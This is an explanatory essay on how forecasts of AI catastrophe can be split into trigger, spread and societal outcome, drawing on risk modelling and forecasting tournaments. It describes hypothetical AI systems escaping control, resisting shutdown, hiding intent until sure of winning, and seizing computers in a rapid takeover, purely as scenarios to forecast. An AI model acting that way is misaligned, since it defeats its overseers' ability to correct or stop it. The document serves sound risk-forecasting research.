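# Forecasting AI catastrophes in stages: trigger, propagation and societal outcome

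## What a forecast of AI disaster claims, and how a forecast is checked

A forecast of AI disaster is a prediction that artificial intelligence systems will do serious harm to a society. Researchers, think tanks, betting markets and newspaper columnists produce such forecasts. Some give the probability that an event will happen by a given date, while others warn in general terms that things will end badly. Governments and companies read them when deciding what to prepare for. Political scientists and statisticians have worked out, mostly on other subjects, how to write predictions that can be graded later. Their methods are hard to apply to AI disaster, partly because a typical forecast of disaster combines several predictions.

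The forecast "AI will escape control and cause a catastrophe" combines three claims: an AI system will do harm that nobody authorised (the trigger), the effects will spread past the first victim despite attempts to contain them (propagation), and the spread will end in harm to a whole population, economy or political order (the societal outcome). Either of the first two can come true without the next. An AI agent might break into a company's server, and the company's engineers might shut it out within the hour. Or the agent might leave a malicious program on fifty thousand machines, which would disrupt many people's lives for a week without damaging the wider economy. So a person can consistently give the first claim a 90% probability and the whole forecast 1%, and two people who disagree about the forecast may agree about most of its claims. A catastrophe could also happen without any escape,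 if a government used an obedient AI system to do something terrible.

Predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) have the same problem. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate the date when a capability first exists from the dates when it is widely used and when large social effects begin, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gap could be much shorter for AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but forecasters still need to estimate it.

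### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast gives the probability that a stated event will happen by a deadline, while a scenario describes a course of events and need not include a probability. The prediction expert Peter Scoblic and the political scientist Philip Tetlock explain the difference in their Foreign Affairs essay *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). They write that scenario planning grew out of early work on nuclear war. Planners had no past nuclear exchanges to learn from, so Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote imaginary ones to give them "ersatz experience."

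A scenario can be useful without being likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* offers policymakers ten different endings, including some in which AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses. The ten cannot all happen, so the ones that don't should not count as failed forecasts. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran participants through a "robot insurgency." The exercise was useful even if no such insurgency ever happens, because participants came away wanting quicker analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis.

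A good story can mislead because it feels probable. Each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to occur, since one more thing has to happen as described. Scoblic and Tetlock give the example of a reader who thinks a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause. That is impossible, because the second includes the first.

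*AI 2027* is an example of a scenario that people grade as though it were a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published it in April 2025. It describes AI agents beginning to automate AI research during 2027, followed by an arms race between the United States and China. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* disclosed that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median date for the takeoff (the date by which he thought it had a 50% chance of having happened) from 2027 to 2028. The post said the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still his single most likely year and because changing it would be annoying.

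About nine months later, the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median. If a forecaster thinks an event will probably come soon but might take decades, the most likely year falls well before the median. According to the project, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030. This brought him closer to the sceptics, but by less than the headlines implied.

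The team had made the mistake easy by publishing a story with dates in it alongside research appendices, so that it read like a forecast. On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers bets to anyone who disagrees about a forecast, and describes April 2027 as the last period in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction." Readers can tell from this roughly where the forecast turns into a story, but not what odds to hold the writers to afterwards. Admirers can make the opposite error from the newspapers by counting every early detail that comes true as support for the ending.

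### Turning a worry into a question

Forecasters use a few terms to describe how a claim is made precise enough to check. Operationalization means turning a vague claim into a question that has a definite answer. For example, "Will it be a hard winter?" becomes "Will the airport weather station record ten days below freezing before 1 March?" The resolution criterion is the written rule that settles the answer and names the evidence, such as "The train counts as late if the operator's website shows it arriving more than five minutes after the timetabled time." The deadline is the date by which the event must happen. Without a deadline, a promise such as "I'll pay you back" can never be shown to be false. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another has occurred, such as a 70% chance that a club calls off Saturday's match if it rains. The joint probability is the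 chance that all the events occur. If the chance of rain is 40%, the chance that it rains and the club calls off the match is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%.

Scoblic and Tetlock use a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what the questioner meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" does not. "Will AI escape control?" also fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which system is meant, whose control it would escape, and whether an escape lasting ten minutes counts.

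Such questions are harder to make precise than they seem, because their key terms can be defined in several ways. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* reports a colleague's count of at least five operationalizations of "human-level AGI," and notes that "existential risk" might mean human extinction or the loss of much of what humanity could have become. The choice of definition can change the answers by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the same respondents' median for the "full automation of labor" was 2116. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between being able to do a job and taking it over, but many readers would treat the two as the same question.

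Even carefully written questions sometimes cannot be resolved. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, estimate that Metaculus, a leading forecasting site, has annulled about 8% of its questions. They built a system in which AI agents write the questions. A typical one was whether the US Centers for Disease Control would report at least 2,000 measles cases for 2025 by 31 December. This question specifies an event, a source, a threshold and a date. A human expert checked 100 of the system's 1,499 questions and found three with no valid answer. In all three, the named source lacked the data, in one case because a government shutdown had halted collection. It is therefore prudent to name a second source when writing a question.

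Resolving a question as "no" is difficult when the event could have happened without attracting attention. If the United States attacked Greenland, everybody would hear about it, so a lack of reports is enough to answer "no". A new entry in a sanctions database is easier to miss, and the AI agents that Bosse and colleagues used to resolve questions got one of that kind wrong. A minor AI accident inside one company would probably also be easy to miss.

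### Grading a probability

If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in a given year and it happens, that doesn't refute the forecast, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A year without the event wouldn't confirm the forecast either, since someone who gave it a 1% chance would also have expected it not to happen.

The most common measure of a probability forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while a 5% forecast scores about 0.90 and 0.0025. If the true chance is 20%, the first forecaster will average 0.16 over many such questions and the second about 0.18. Forecasters therefore expect their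 best score when they report the probability they actually believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. On any single one of these questions, though, the event probably won't happen, and then the 5% forecast will score better even though it was further from the true chance.

A single event still gives some evidence about which forecaster to trust. If it happens, an onlooker who trusted the two equally beforehand should favour the 20% forecaster over the 5% forecaster by four to one, because the first gave it four times the probability. If it doesn't happen, the onlooker should favour the 5% forecaster, but only by about 1.2 to one.

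Bosse and colleagues explain that it takes many questions to tell good forecasters from slightly worse ones, because each question resolves as yes or no and doesn't reveal the underlying probability. They give the example of a good 70% forecast and a poor 60% one. We can calculate how many questions this would take if the events were independent and each had a true chance of 70%. After ten events, a forecaster who always says 70% would have a better Brier score than one who always says 60% only about 65% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take more than two hundred events.

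A forecaster also needs to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, which takes more than calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. About 29% of the questions in the Bosse study resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 29% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated without showing which events were more likely. That forecaster would have scored about 0.21. The best AI model in the study, which could make that distinction, scored 0.134.

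Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check a forecast against hundreds of them. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of some great disaster. The disaster takes fifty years to arrive on average, and until then the people who say 0% have a slightly better record than the people who say 2%. The sceptic's better record is weak evidence, and a single disaster would be weak evidence for the alarmist's numbers for the same reason.

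### Who makes the forecasts

In a forecasting tournament, organizers put the same dated questions to many people and score the answers. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, ran the best-known one, with questions such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within a year. Tetlock recruited volunteers for it, trained them to think in probabilities and put them into teams. Scoblic and Tetlock report that the top performers on Tetlock's own team scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. Such people are now called superforecasters, meaning generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. But Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than guess on events three to five years away.

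In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI after months of debate. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys specialists about AI over time to track how their views change. In its first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected AI to rank as a "technology of the century" by 2040.

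On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Polymarket and Kalshi are the big real-money markets, while Manifold runs mainly on play money. Metaculus users instead enter probabilities, which the site scores and combines. Markets react fast, but Sarma and colleagues write that they are weaker on distant questions, because traders' money is tied up until the answer comes and one rich participant can push the price where few people trade. The Metaculus date for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, using a definition of AGI that is easier to meet than most.

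There is little evidence of how well anyone forecasts AI. The research group Convergence Analysis cites a Brier score of 0.207 for Metaculus on yes-or-no questions about AI, where answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field has no resolved forecasts about AGI itself to learn from. Superforecasters earned their reputations by forecasting elections and exchange rates, and AI researchers earned theirs by building AI systems, so neither reputation is much evidence of skill at forecasting an AI disaster.

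### From scenarios to clusters of questions

Scoblic and Tetlock wanted to combine scenarios with forecasts because scenarios cover too much for a planner to act on, while forecasts cover too little. For example, a planner can't learn what Vladimir Putin's departure would mean from a good estimate of the probability that he will give up power within two years. They proposed using clusters of questions, in which forecasters estimate the probabilities of near-term events that would suggest a long-range scenario is unfolding.

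They illustrate it with four scenarios that RAND had written for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China." For the triumphant one, they propose asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island that Taiwan holds, at the end of 2020, whether Chinese growth would exceed 10% in 2023, and when China's international television network would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. Precise wording leaves analysts less room to read their expectations into events. Including questions that could count against the scenario reduces this bias further, and using varied questions keeps analysts from giving any one sign too much weight. The probabilities can also change before the events happen, which gives planners earlier warning.

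The answer to both dated questions turned out to be no. Taiwan kept the island, and official Chinese growth for 2023 was about 5%. Scoblic and Tetlock give only general guidance on how far this should lower anyone's belief in a triumphant China in 2050. They say that one signpost should not be decisive, but that several pointing the same way may justify a change of strategy. The proposal's weakness is that forecasters get a score for each signpost, but nobody scores the judgement that connects the signposts to the scenario.

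Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) soon applied the idea on Foretell, a public forecasting site it built. CSET's *Forecasting the Future of the DOD-Silicon Valley Relationship* describes breaking a large question into measurable parts to find out where experts disagree. Foretell became INFER and then the RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose *Issue Decomposition* (2022) lays out the procedure. A forecaster starts from a strategic issue, lists the drivers that push it one way or another, finds signals that show where each driver is heading, and writes a forecast question for each signal. The programme has since closed. Its archive lists 3,433 forecasters and 409 published questions, 298 of them scored. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, presents a newer version from RAND and Metaculus that keeps only the questions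 with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers should change a forecaster's mind the most about the larger issue.

Staged forecasting of AI catastrophes follows this line of work in breaking a long story into short, checkable pieces, but the pieces differ in kind. A large African television audience would be a sign of Chinese triumph, but China could triumph without one. The trigger, by contrast, is part of the catastrophe itself, so the predicted disaster cannot happen unless an AI system does the initial harm.

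Suppose somebody warns in 2026 that AI will escape control and cause a catastrophe, and in 2028 an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The forecaster says the warning came true. A sceptic replies that this was no catastrophe, because the hospital was running again within days. The warning was too vague to settle who is right. What must a forecaster record in advance so that other people can later check whether the forecast was correct?

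## Dividing a catastrophe into trigger, propagation and outcome

The forecaster and the sceptic would have less to argue about if the forecaster had given separate probabilities for a break-in, its spread to other organisations and lasting harm to the country. They could then agree that only the break-in happened. To make such a forecast, the forecaster has to decide where one stage ends and the next begins. Researchers who study human extinction and engineers who study nuclear accidents have both worked on this problem.

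### Origin, scaling and endgame

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) contains the closest published model. The model divides a disaster into origin (how it starts), scaling (how it reaches a global scale) and endgame (how it reaches everyone). Each phase has a matching defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and rebuild.

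They then classify disasters by how they get past each defence, as in these four examples.

| Disaster | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it reaches everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | Many small steps, as each patient infects others | People carry it wherever they go |
| An asteroid hits the Earth | Nature | It is global at once | Dust stops crops from growing |
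| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | Accident | A few people control many weapons | Nuclear winter |
| An AI agent learns unexpectedly fast and kills people who might interfere with its goals | Nobody foresaw the danger | One improvement makes it far more powerful | It deliberately pursues everyone |

The probability that a given risk causes extinction by some date is p = c × g × e, where c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe of this kind kills everyone. If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 5%, then p is 0.1%. Halving any of the three halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which one they can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100% and hard to reduce, so the researchers would spend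 on deflecting asteroids and storing food.

The model needs two changes to fit most forecasts of AI disaster. It starts with the probability of a catastrophe, but the trigger of an AI disaster may be a break-in at one company, so the chain has to start earlier. The chain also usually has to end before extinction, the model's final stage, because a year without working banks would be a terrible outcome for a society but nowhere near extinction.

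The formula is correct even if the phases are not independent, because g and e are conditional probabilities, but a forecaster may put the wrong numbers into it. For g, the forecaster needs to know how often response fails when prevention has already failed, and those cases probably involve worse governments and weaker systems than usual. Suppose the world's governments are equally likely to be competent or incompetent, and each of the three defences fails 10% of the time under competent governments and 50% of the time under incompetent ones. Each defence then fails 30% of the time overall, and multiplying the three averages gives 2.7%. The true probability of disaster is 6.3%, almost all of it from the case where governments are incompetent.

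Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe bad global governance as a risk factor, something that weakens the defences but does not itself cause extinction. They acknowledge not modelling how the defences affect each other. For example, traffic restrictions might slow a pandemic but also delay research on a treatment. Halving one probability would then raise another, and p would fall by less than half.

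### Event trees and fault trees

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice of multiplying probabilities along a chain of failures to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. There had been too few reactor meltdowns to estimate their probability by counting them, so the study's engineers broke a meltdown into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results.

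An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard according to whether it holds or fails. In an example with invented numbers, a nuclear plant loses outside power once every twenty years on average, and its backup generators fail to start 1% of the time. If they fail, the crew has a 90% chance of restoring power before the reactor core overheats.

| What happens after the power fails | Calculation | Expected times per year |
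|---|---|---|
| The generators start | 0.05 × 0.99 | 0.0495 |
| The generators fail but the crew restores power in time | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.00045 |
| The generators fail and the crew is too late | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00005 |

Nobody can directly check an estimate that a reactor core overheats about once in 20,000 years, but engineers can check how often the power fails and how often the backup generators start. Forecasters of AI disasters can also break a rare event into steps that are easier to check, with a separate branch for a break-in that staff quickly contain.

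A fault tree works backward from a bad event to the failures that would cause it. If a plant has two backup generators, it loses backup power only when both fail, which engineers draw as an AND gate. Each generator fails if it runs out of fuel or its starter breaks, which they draw as an OR gate. If each generator fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time.

The failures in a catastrophe may not be independent. In 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. An engineer can include a flood that disables every generator at once in a fault tree, but only after recognizing that such a flood could happen.

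### Risk models for AI

Since 2025 several groups have adapted this method, known as probabilistic risk assessment, to AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why adapting it is hard. Engineers can work out how often a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers. Nobody can split a neural network into comparable parts, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never listed. They compare the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore ask assessors to choose broad probability bands instead of exact numbers.

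Wisakanto and colleagues' method traces a path from some property of an AI system to a harm in society. In one example, a system with advanced reasoning exploits a security flaw, which disrupts critical infrastructure and so harms the public. Assessors work forwards along such paths, as in an event tree, and backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. They must also identify the mechanism, or "propagation operator," by which each step leads to the next, such as deliberate misuse or slow accumulation.

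In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI multiply three quantities: how often somebody starts an attack, the probability that the whole sequence of steps succeeds, and the resulting harm. They split the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and how often each one tries, because AI might increase either. They have tried the method mainly on cyberattacks. Experts first estimate each step for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how the number would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular test problem. A computer samples repeatedly from these estimates to produce a range for the yearly damage.

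A single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The team altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the expert was paying attention and had firm views, but not that the other nine probabilities were right. The method also measures harm in dollars, so a million small frauds could count as much as one ruined city. To forecast catastrophes, it would need a threshold for how severe the damage must be.

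All of these models have trouble with steps that depend on each other. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists this as a major obstacle, along with the shortage of data. Murray and colleagues address part of the problem by asking for the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded, but they leave out, for example, the likelihood that more people would attempt attacks if attacks succeeded more often. According to Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, most current models assume that steps are independent, which is "rarely justified." For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related in this way. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends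 choosing an explicit rule for how the steps vary together, but modelers still have to justify the rule they choose.

The totals are also as hard to check as any other forecast of a rare disaster, so the structure of these models deserves more trust than the numbers they produce.

### Where to cut

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers break each path to harm into "discrete, measurable steps." A division is good for forecasting if outsiders can observe whether each stage happened, each stage might not happen even after the previous one has, and each stage has some causes of its own.

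Suppose an AI agent releases a malicious program from a company's network. This release is the trigger, and investigators can find it in the company's logs. Propagation depends on how many other organisations run the same vulnerable software and how fast they fix it. The outcome, meaning whether the spread harms the whole country, depends on other factors, such as whether hospitals can work on paper and how soon banks can reopen.

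"The agent decides to escape" is a poor stage because nobody can reliably observe the decision. "The agent steals a password" and "the agent logs in" are poor as separate stages if the password always works, because the second adds nothing to the first. Murray and colleagues also advise modellers to leave out steps the scenario doesn't need. For instance, public panic might accompany a banking collapse, but the banks could collapse without it.

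A stage can have some causes of its own and still depend on the others. For example, a more skilled AI agent might be better at both breaking in and spreading. But if the break-in fully determined the spread, the forecaster would be treating one event as two stages.

Murray and colleagues find that narrow steps are easier to estimate and show more clearly where a defence would help. But adding steps is not always better, because experts may imagine different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, and their combined estimates may then not describe a coherent scenario. The team generally stops dividing a step once an expert can estimate it, or when there are data on its overall result but not on how that result comes about.

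### Events, premises and capabilities

A stage is an event that either happens by a given date or doesn't, whereas a premise in an argument may have no date. The conclusion of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) depends heavily on the premise that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's labour, but that premise doesn't become true on a particular day. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has six premises, some about events and others about incentives or technical difficulty. Murray and colleagues make a similar distinction between their own models, which follow the order of events, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

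A capability milestone is not a trigger, even though it has a date. An AI model that solves a hard hacking problem in a test has harmed nobody. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities "risk sources" because harm also requires somebody to use them and a target with weak defences. A forecaster can still make a capability the first condition in a chain, as Wisakanto and colleagues do when they multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability of misuse if it exists and the probability of harm if someone misuses it. But forecasters shouldn't announce that the trigger has occurred when a model passes the test, or dismiss a real break-in because the AI agent responsible would have failed the test.

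### Gradual loss of influence

Some scenarios have no obvious trigger. Kulveit and colleagues describe one in which companies and governments hand more and more work and decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. Each AI system may do what its owner asks, and nobody has to break the law, but people lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state until they can no longer get it back.

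A forecaster can adapt the stages by using thresholds instead of events. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, so the first question might be whether their share will fall below 45% by 2040 and stay there for five years. The next might be whether workers' economic loss spreads to politics. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, so the forecaster could ask what share of tax revenue comes from wages. For the outcome, the forecaster would need a measure of whether citizens can still change what their government does.

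This makes the scenario easier to check, but crossing a threshold is weaker evidence than a break-in. Labour's share of income could fall for reasons largely unrelated to AI. It could also fall without much harm if most people owned shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version in which people grow richer while losing influence. They list where the tipping points lie as an open question, so any threshold is partly a guess. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as labour-market disruption.

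Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised opposition. Real societies might fight over AI, he argues, and the trend might split or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would weaken the resistance. Dividing the scenario into stages lets the two sides disagree about a specific number. Someone persuaded by Jedlička might expect labour's share of income to fall but give a low probability that people's political influence will fall too.

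### Several small triggers

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which a single powerful AI system causes abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until a further shock brings it down. In the paper's example of an accumulative catastrophe, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have destroyed public trust, and criminals break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars.

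By the time of the blackout, AI systems have been causing harm for years, so "the first harm" would be a useless trigger. A forecaster could instead choose the attack on the grids as the trigger and treat the earlier damage as background conditions, each with its own threshold. The probability of propagation then needs two estimates, one for a society in good shape and one for a society in bad shape, because the same attack might cause a miserable week in the first and a collapse in the second. This approach no longer gives a simple account of the cause, since the attack is only part of the explanation.

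Triggers can also combine. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The airport was congested because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to it, so planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A forecaster who considered the attack and the collision separately would have missed the connection.

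The usual formula for combining several triggers doesn't account for two that might each be nearly harmless alone but disastrous together. If each of five independent triggers has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The forecaster can write a question about two triggers happening in the same month, but there will be too many combinations to cover them all.

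Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring of critical thresholds. That is a good reason to collect data, but the paper leaves others to work out the values of those thresholds, so forecasters can't yet score its claims.

### A takeover within days

In a decisive scenario, a superintelligent AI system might seize computers, use them to become more capable and then seize much more, all within days and without warning. In theory, this takeover still has stages, because the system has to break out, spread despite attempts to stop it and then defeat or kill people. But forecasters would have no time after the trigger to revise their probabilities for the later stages, and if the takeover succeeded, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

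The division is also less useful for estimating the probability. If such a system would almost certainly spread once it broke out, nearly all the uncertainty is in the trigger, as with an asteroid strike. Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would be especially misleading, because a system clever enough to beat one of them might well beat them all. Four safeguards that each stop 90% of ordinary attacks would together let through one attack in 10,000 only if they failed independently.

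Forecasters can partly adapt by asking about failed attempts, since a weaker system might break out and get caught. Companies can also run drills to see how fast they could shut such a system down. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that whether a disaster is too fast to stop depends on how quickly people can respond, which could improve. However, some people who fear a sudden takeover think that a capable system would wait until it was confident of winning. If they are right, there may be no failed attempts to count, and years without a trigger would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Dividing that scenario into stages makes the reasoning clearer but hardly makes the forecast easier to check.

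### The bias towards visible steps

These cases suggest that the whole method favours scenarios with visible steps. Forecasters can write many questions about a cyberattack on banks, but few about a hidden plot or a slow loss of influence. After several years, the cyberattack scenario will have a record of resolved forecasts, and officials may start to think it is the more likely danger. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they favoured historically common scenarios. They think this is acceptable for the next twelve months, when new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk. That defence wouldn't work for a forecast about 2040. Experts at the workshop held by Jackson and colleagues noted that models covering only some scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk.

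A forecaster can account for routes to catastrophe that the stages leave out by giving them their own probability. Risk modellers call this probability a leak term, and Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. A forecaster worried about AI might instead give 1% to a catastrophe that begins with a cyberattack and 2% to a catastrophe by any other route. Readers could then see that most of the worry concerns things the staged questions don't test. If an AI-driven cyberattack later happened, the forecaster would need a separate argument for raising the 2%.

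## Writing questions for the trigger and for its spread

After dividing a catastrophe into stages, a forecaster has to write a question for each one. The trigger question can be hard to write, even though a trigger takes only one AI system doing some harm. Everybody would notice a national collapse, but the only people who know about a break-in may work for the company that suffered it, and they may prefer to call it a software fault.

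### The six parts of a resolution criterion

A resolution criterion for a trigger needs an event, a threshold, a source, a deadline, a rule for doubtful cases and an attribution clause defining when a harm counts as caused by AI. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* cover most of these parts and advise writers not to worry about being too pedantic.

The event has to be something outsiders can recognise. That can be hard even with an everyday word like "suit", which is much less vague than "escape" or "going rogue". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most of the press at first declined to call a suit, though some journalists later did. The people who settle Polymarket's disputes switched sides several times before deciding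 on "no".

If the threshold is too low, routine faults will meet it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, reprints a public question on whether an AI will "escape containment" by 2029. It resolves yes if an AI ends up running on a second server unintentionally, so a faulty backup program might be enough. Another question requires an AI malfunction that kills at least 100 people or does $1 billion of damage. A malfunction would usually have to spread to do that much harm, so this threshold mixes the later stages with the trigger. A "no" would not show whether AI systems behaved well or people contained their failures. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions combine several conditions. That may be true of questions meant to warn of danger, but a forecaster who wants to know which stage failed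 has to ask about each condition separately.

A source can be wrong, or change after the question resolves. *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience, which was to resolve when a major news source published the number. The New York Times printed one figure within minutes of the ceremony and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi kept the first. In another case, Polymarket used Institute for the Study of War maps to decide whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. Hours before the market resolved, the map changed to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened. The institute later called the change unapproved and fired a staff member. Early explanations of computer failures often change, so a question about an AI incident should specify which version of a report counts.

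A trigger question needs one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, about an incident causing over $100 million in damage in 2026, requires the incident to be publicly documented by 31 December 2026. If an AI system ruined a company on 20 December, investigators would have eleven days to find the cause and add up the losses. A trader was told that any incident in 2026 counts, even one from before the market opened, but an incident that became public only in January 2027 would miss the deadline. Even careful teams make mistakes with dates, and one question that McCaslin and colleagues list under 2027 has a deadline of 2030 in its text.

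Attribution is probably the hardest part. Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to steal from a bank, and the agent also shuts down the bank's payment system without being asked. The Manifold question excludes damage from human misuse but includes damage from an AI acting outside its developers' intentions, and this incident involves both. Under one of the institute's questions, an incident counts unless later analyses attribute it entirely to human error or malice, so this one would count. Another of its questions uses a "but for" test, which requires that the damage wouldn't have happened without AI, so the answer would depend on whether the criminal could have done the same thing by hand. This test will also become looser as AI writes more of the world's software, because more ordinary computer failures will pass it.

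Examples are a good way to settle doubtful cases in advance. Manifold's *Will an AI system be known to have resisted shutdown*, which covered the period to the end of 2024 and resolved no, includes several. A consumer drone that flew away because it had learned its owner meant to switch it off would count. A chatbot that begged its user not to end the conversation wouldn't, and neither would a study designed to make an AI resist. A military drone that attacked its operator wouldn't count either if no other details came out, since something other than resistance to shutdown could explain the attack.

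### What happened and what became public

The Manifold question about shutdown is whether an AI is *known* to have resisted. Its author would count resistance as known if OpenAI announced it and AI researchers widely accepted the announcement, but not if the only evidence were rumours on Twitter.

Many triggers will happen inside companies that have reasons to keep quiet. Since January 2025, banks in the European Union have had to report major computer failures to their regulators, but the regulators don't have to publish the reports. "An AI system halted a bank's payments" and "a regulator publicly confirmed that an AI system halted a bank's payments" therefore have different probabilities. A new disclosure law could double the number of confirmed incidents even if the number of actual incidents stayed the same.

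Mixing the two also distorts the forecasts for later stages. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an AI system will halt payments at some bank, and a 20% chance that such a halt would spread. Regulators would certainly confirm a halt that spread, but would confirm only half of those that didn't. The chance of a confirmed halt is then 6%. The chance that a confirmed halt has spread is one in three, rather than 20%, because all the unconfirmed halts are ones that didn't spread.

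| Numbers the forecaster multiplies | Result |
|---|---|
| Any halt (10%) × spread after any halt (20%) | 2% |
| Confirmed halt (6%) × spread after a confirmed halt (one third) | 2% |
| Any halt (10%) × spread after a confirmed halt (one third) | 3.3% |
| Confirmed halt (6%) × spread after any halt (20%) | 1.2% |

The true chance of a halt that spreads is 2%. A forecaster can arrive at this figure by either of the first two routes, but has to use the same kind of halt in the question about the trigger and the question about its spread.

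### From an expert's worry to a question

To develop their questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each and asked which events would most change their minds about the risk of AI causing human extinction. They considered asking the experts for resolution criteria a poor use of interview time, so a separate team of eight question writers produced those afterwards.

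One writer drafted several versions of a question for each expert's idea, then judged how much of the idea each version captured, and how efficiently. The writer then imagined false positives (events that would resolve the question yes even though the expert's worry hadn't come true) and false negatives (events that would resolve it no even though the worry had come true). The writer also considered whether anyone could find out the answer in practice, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. The rest of the team commented on the drafts, and the person who had interviewed the expert had the final say.

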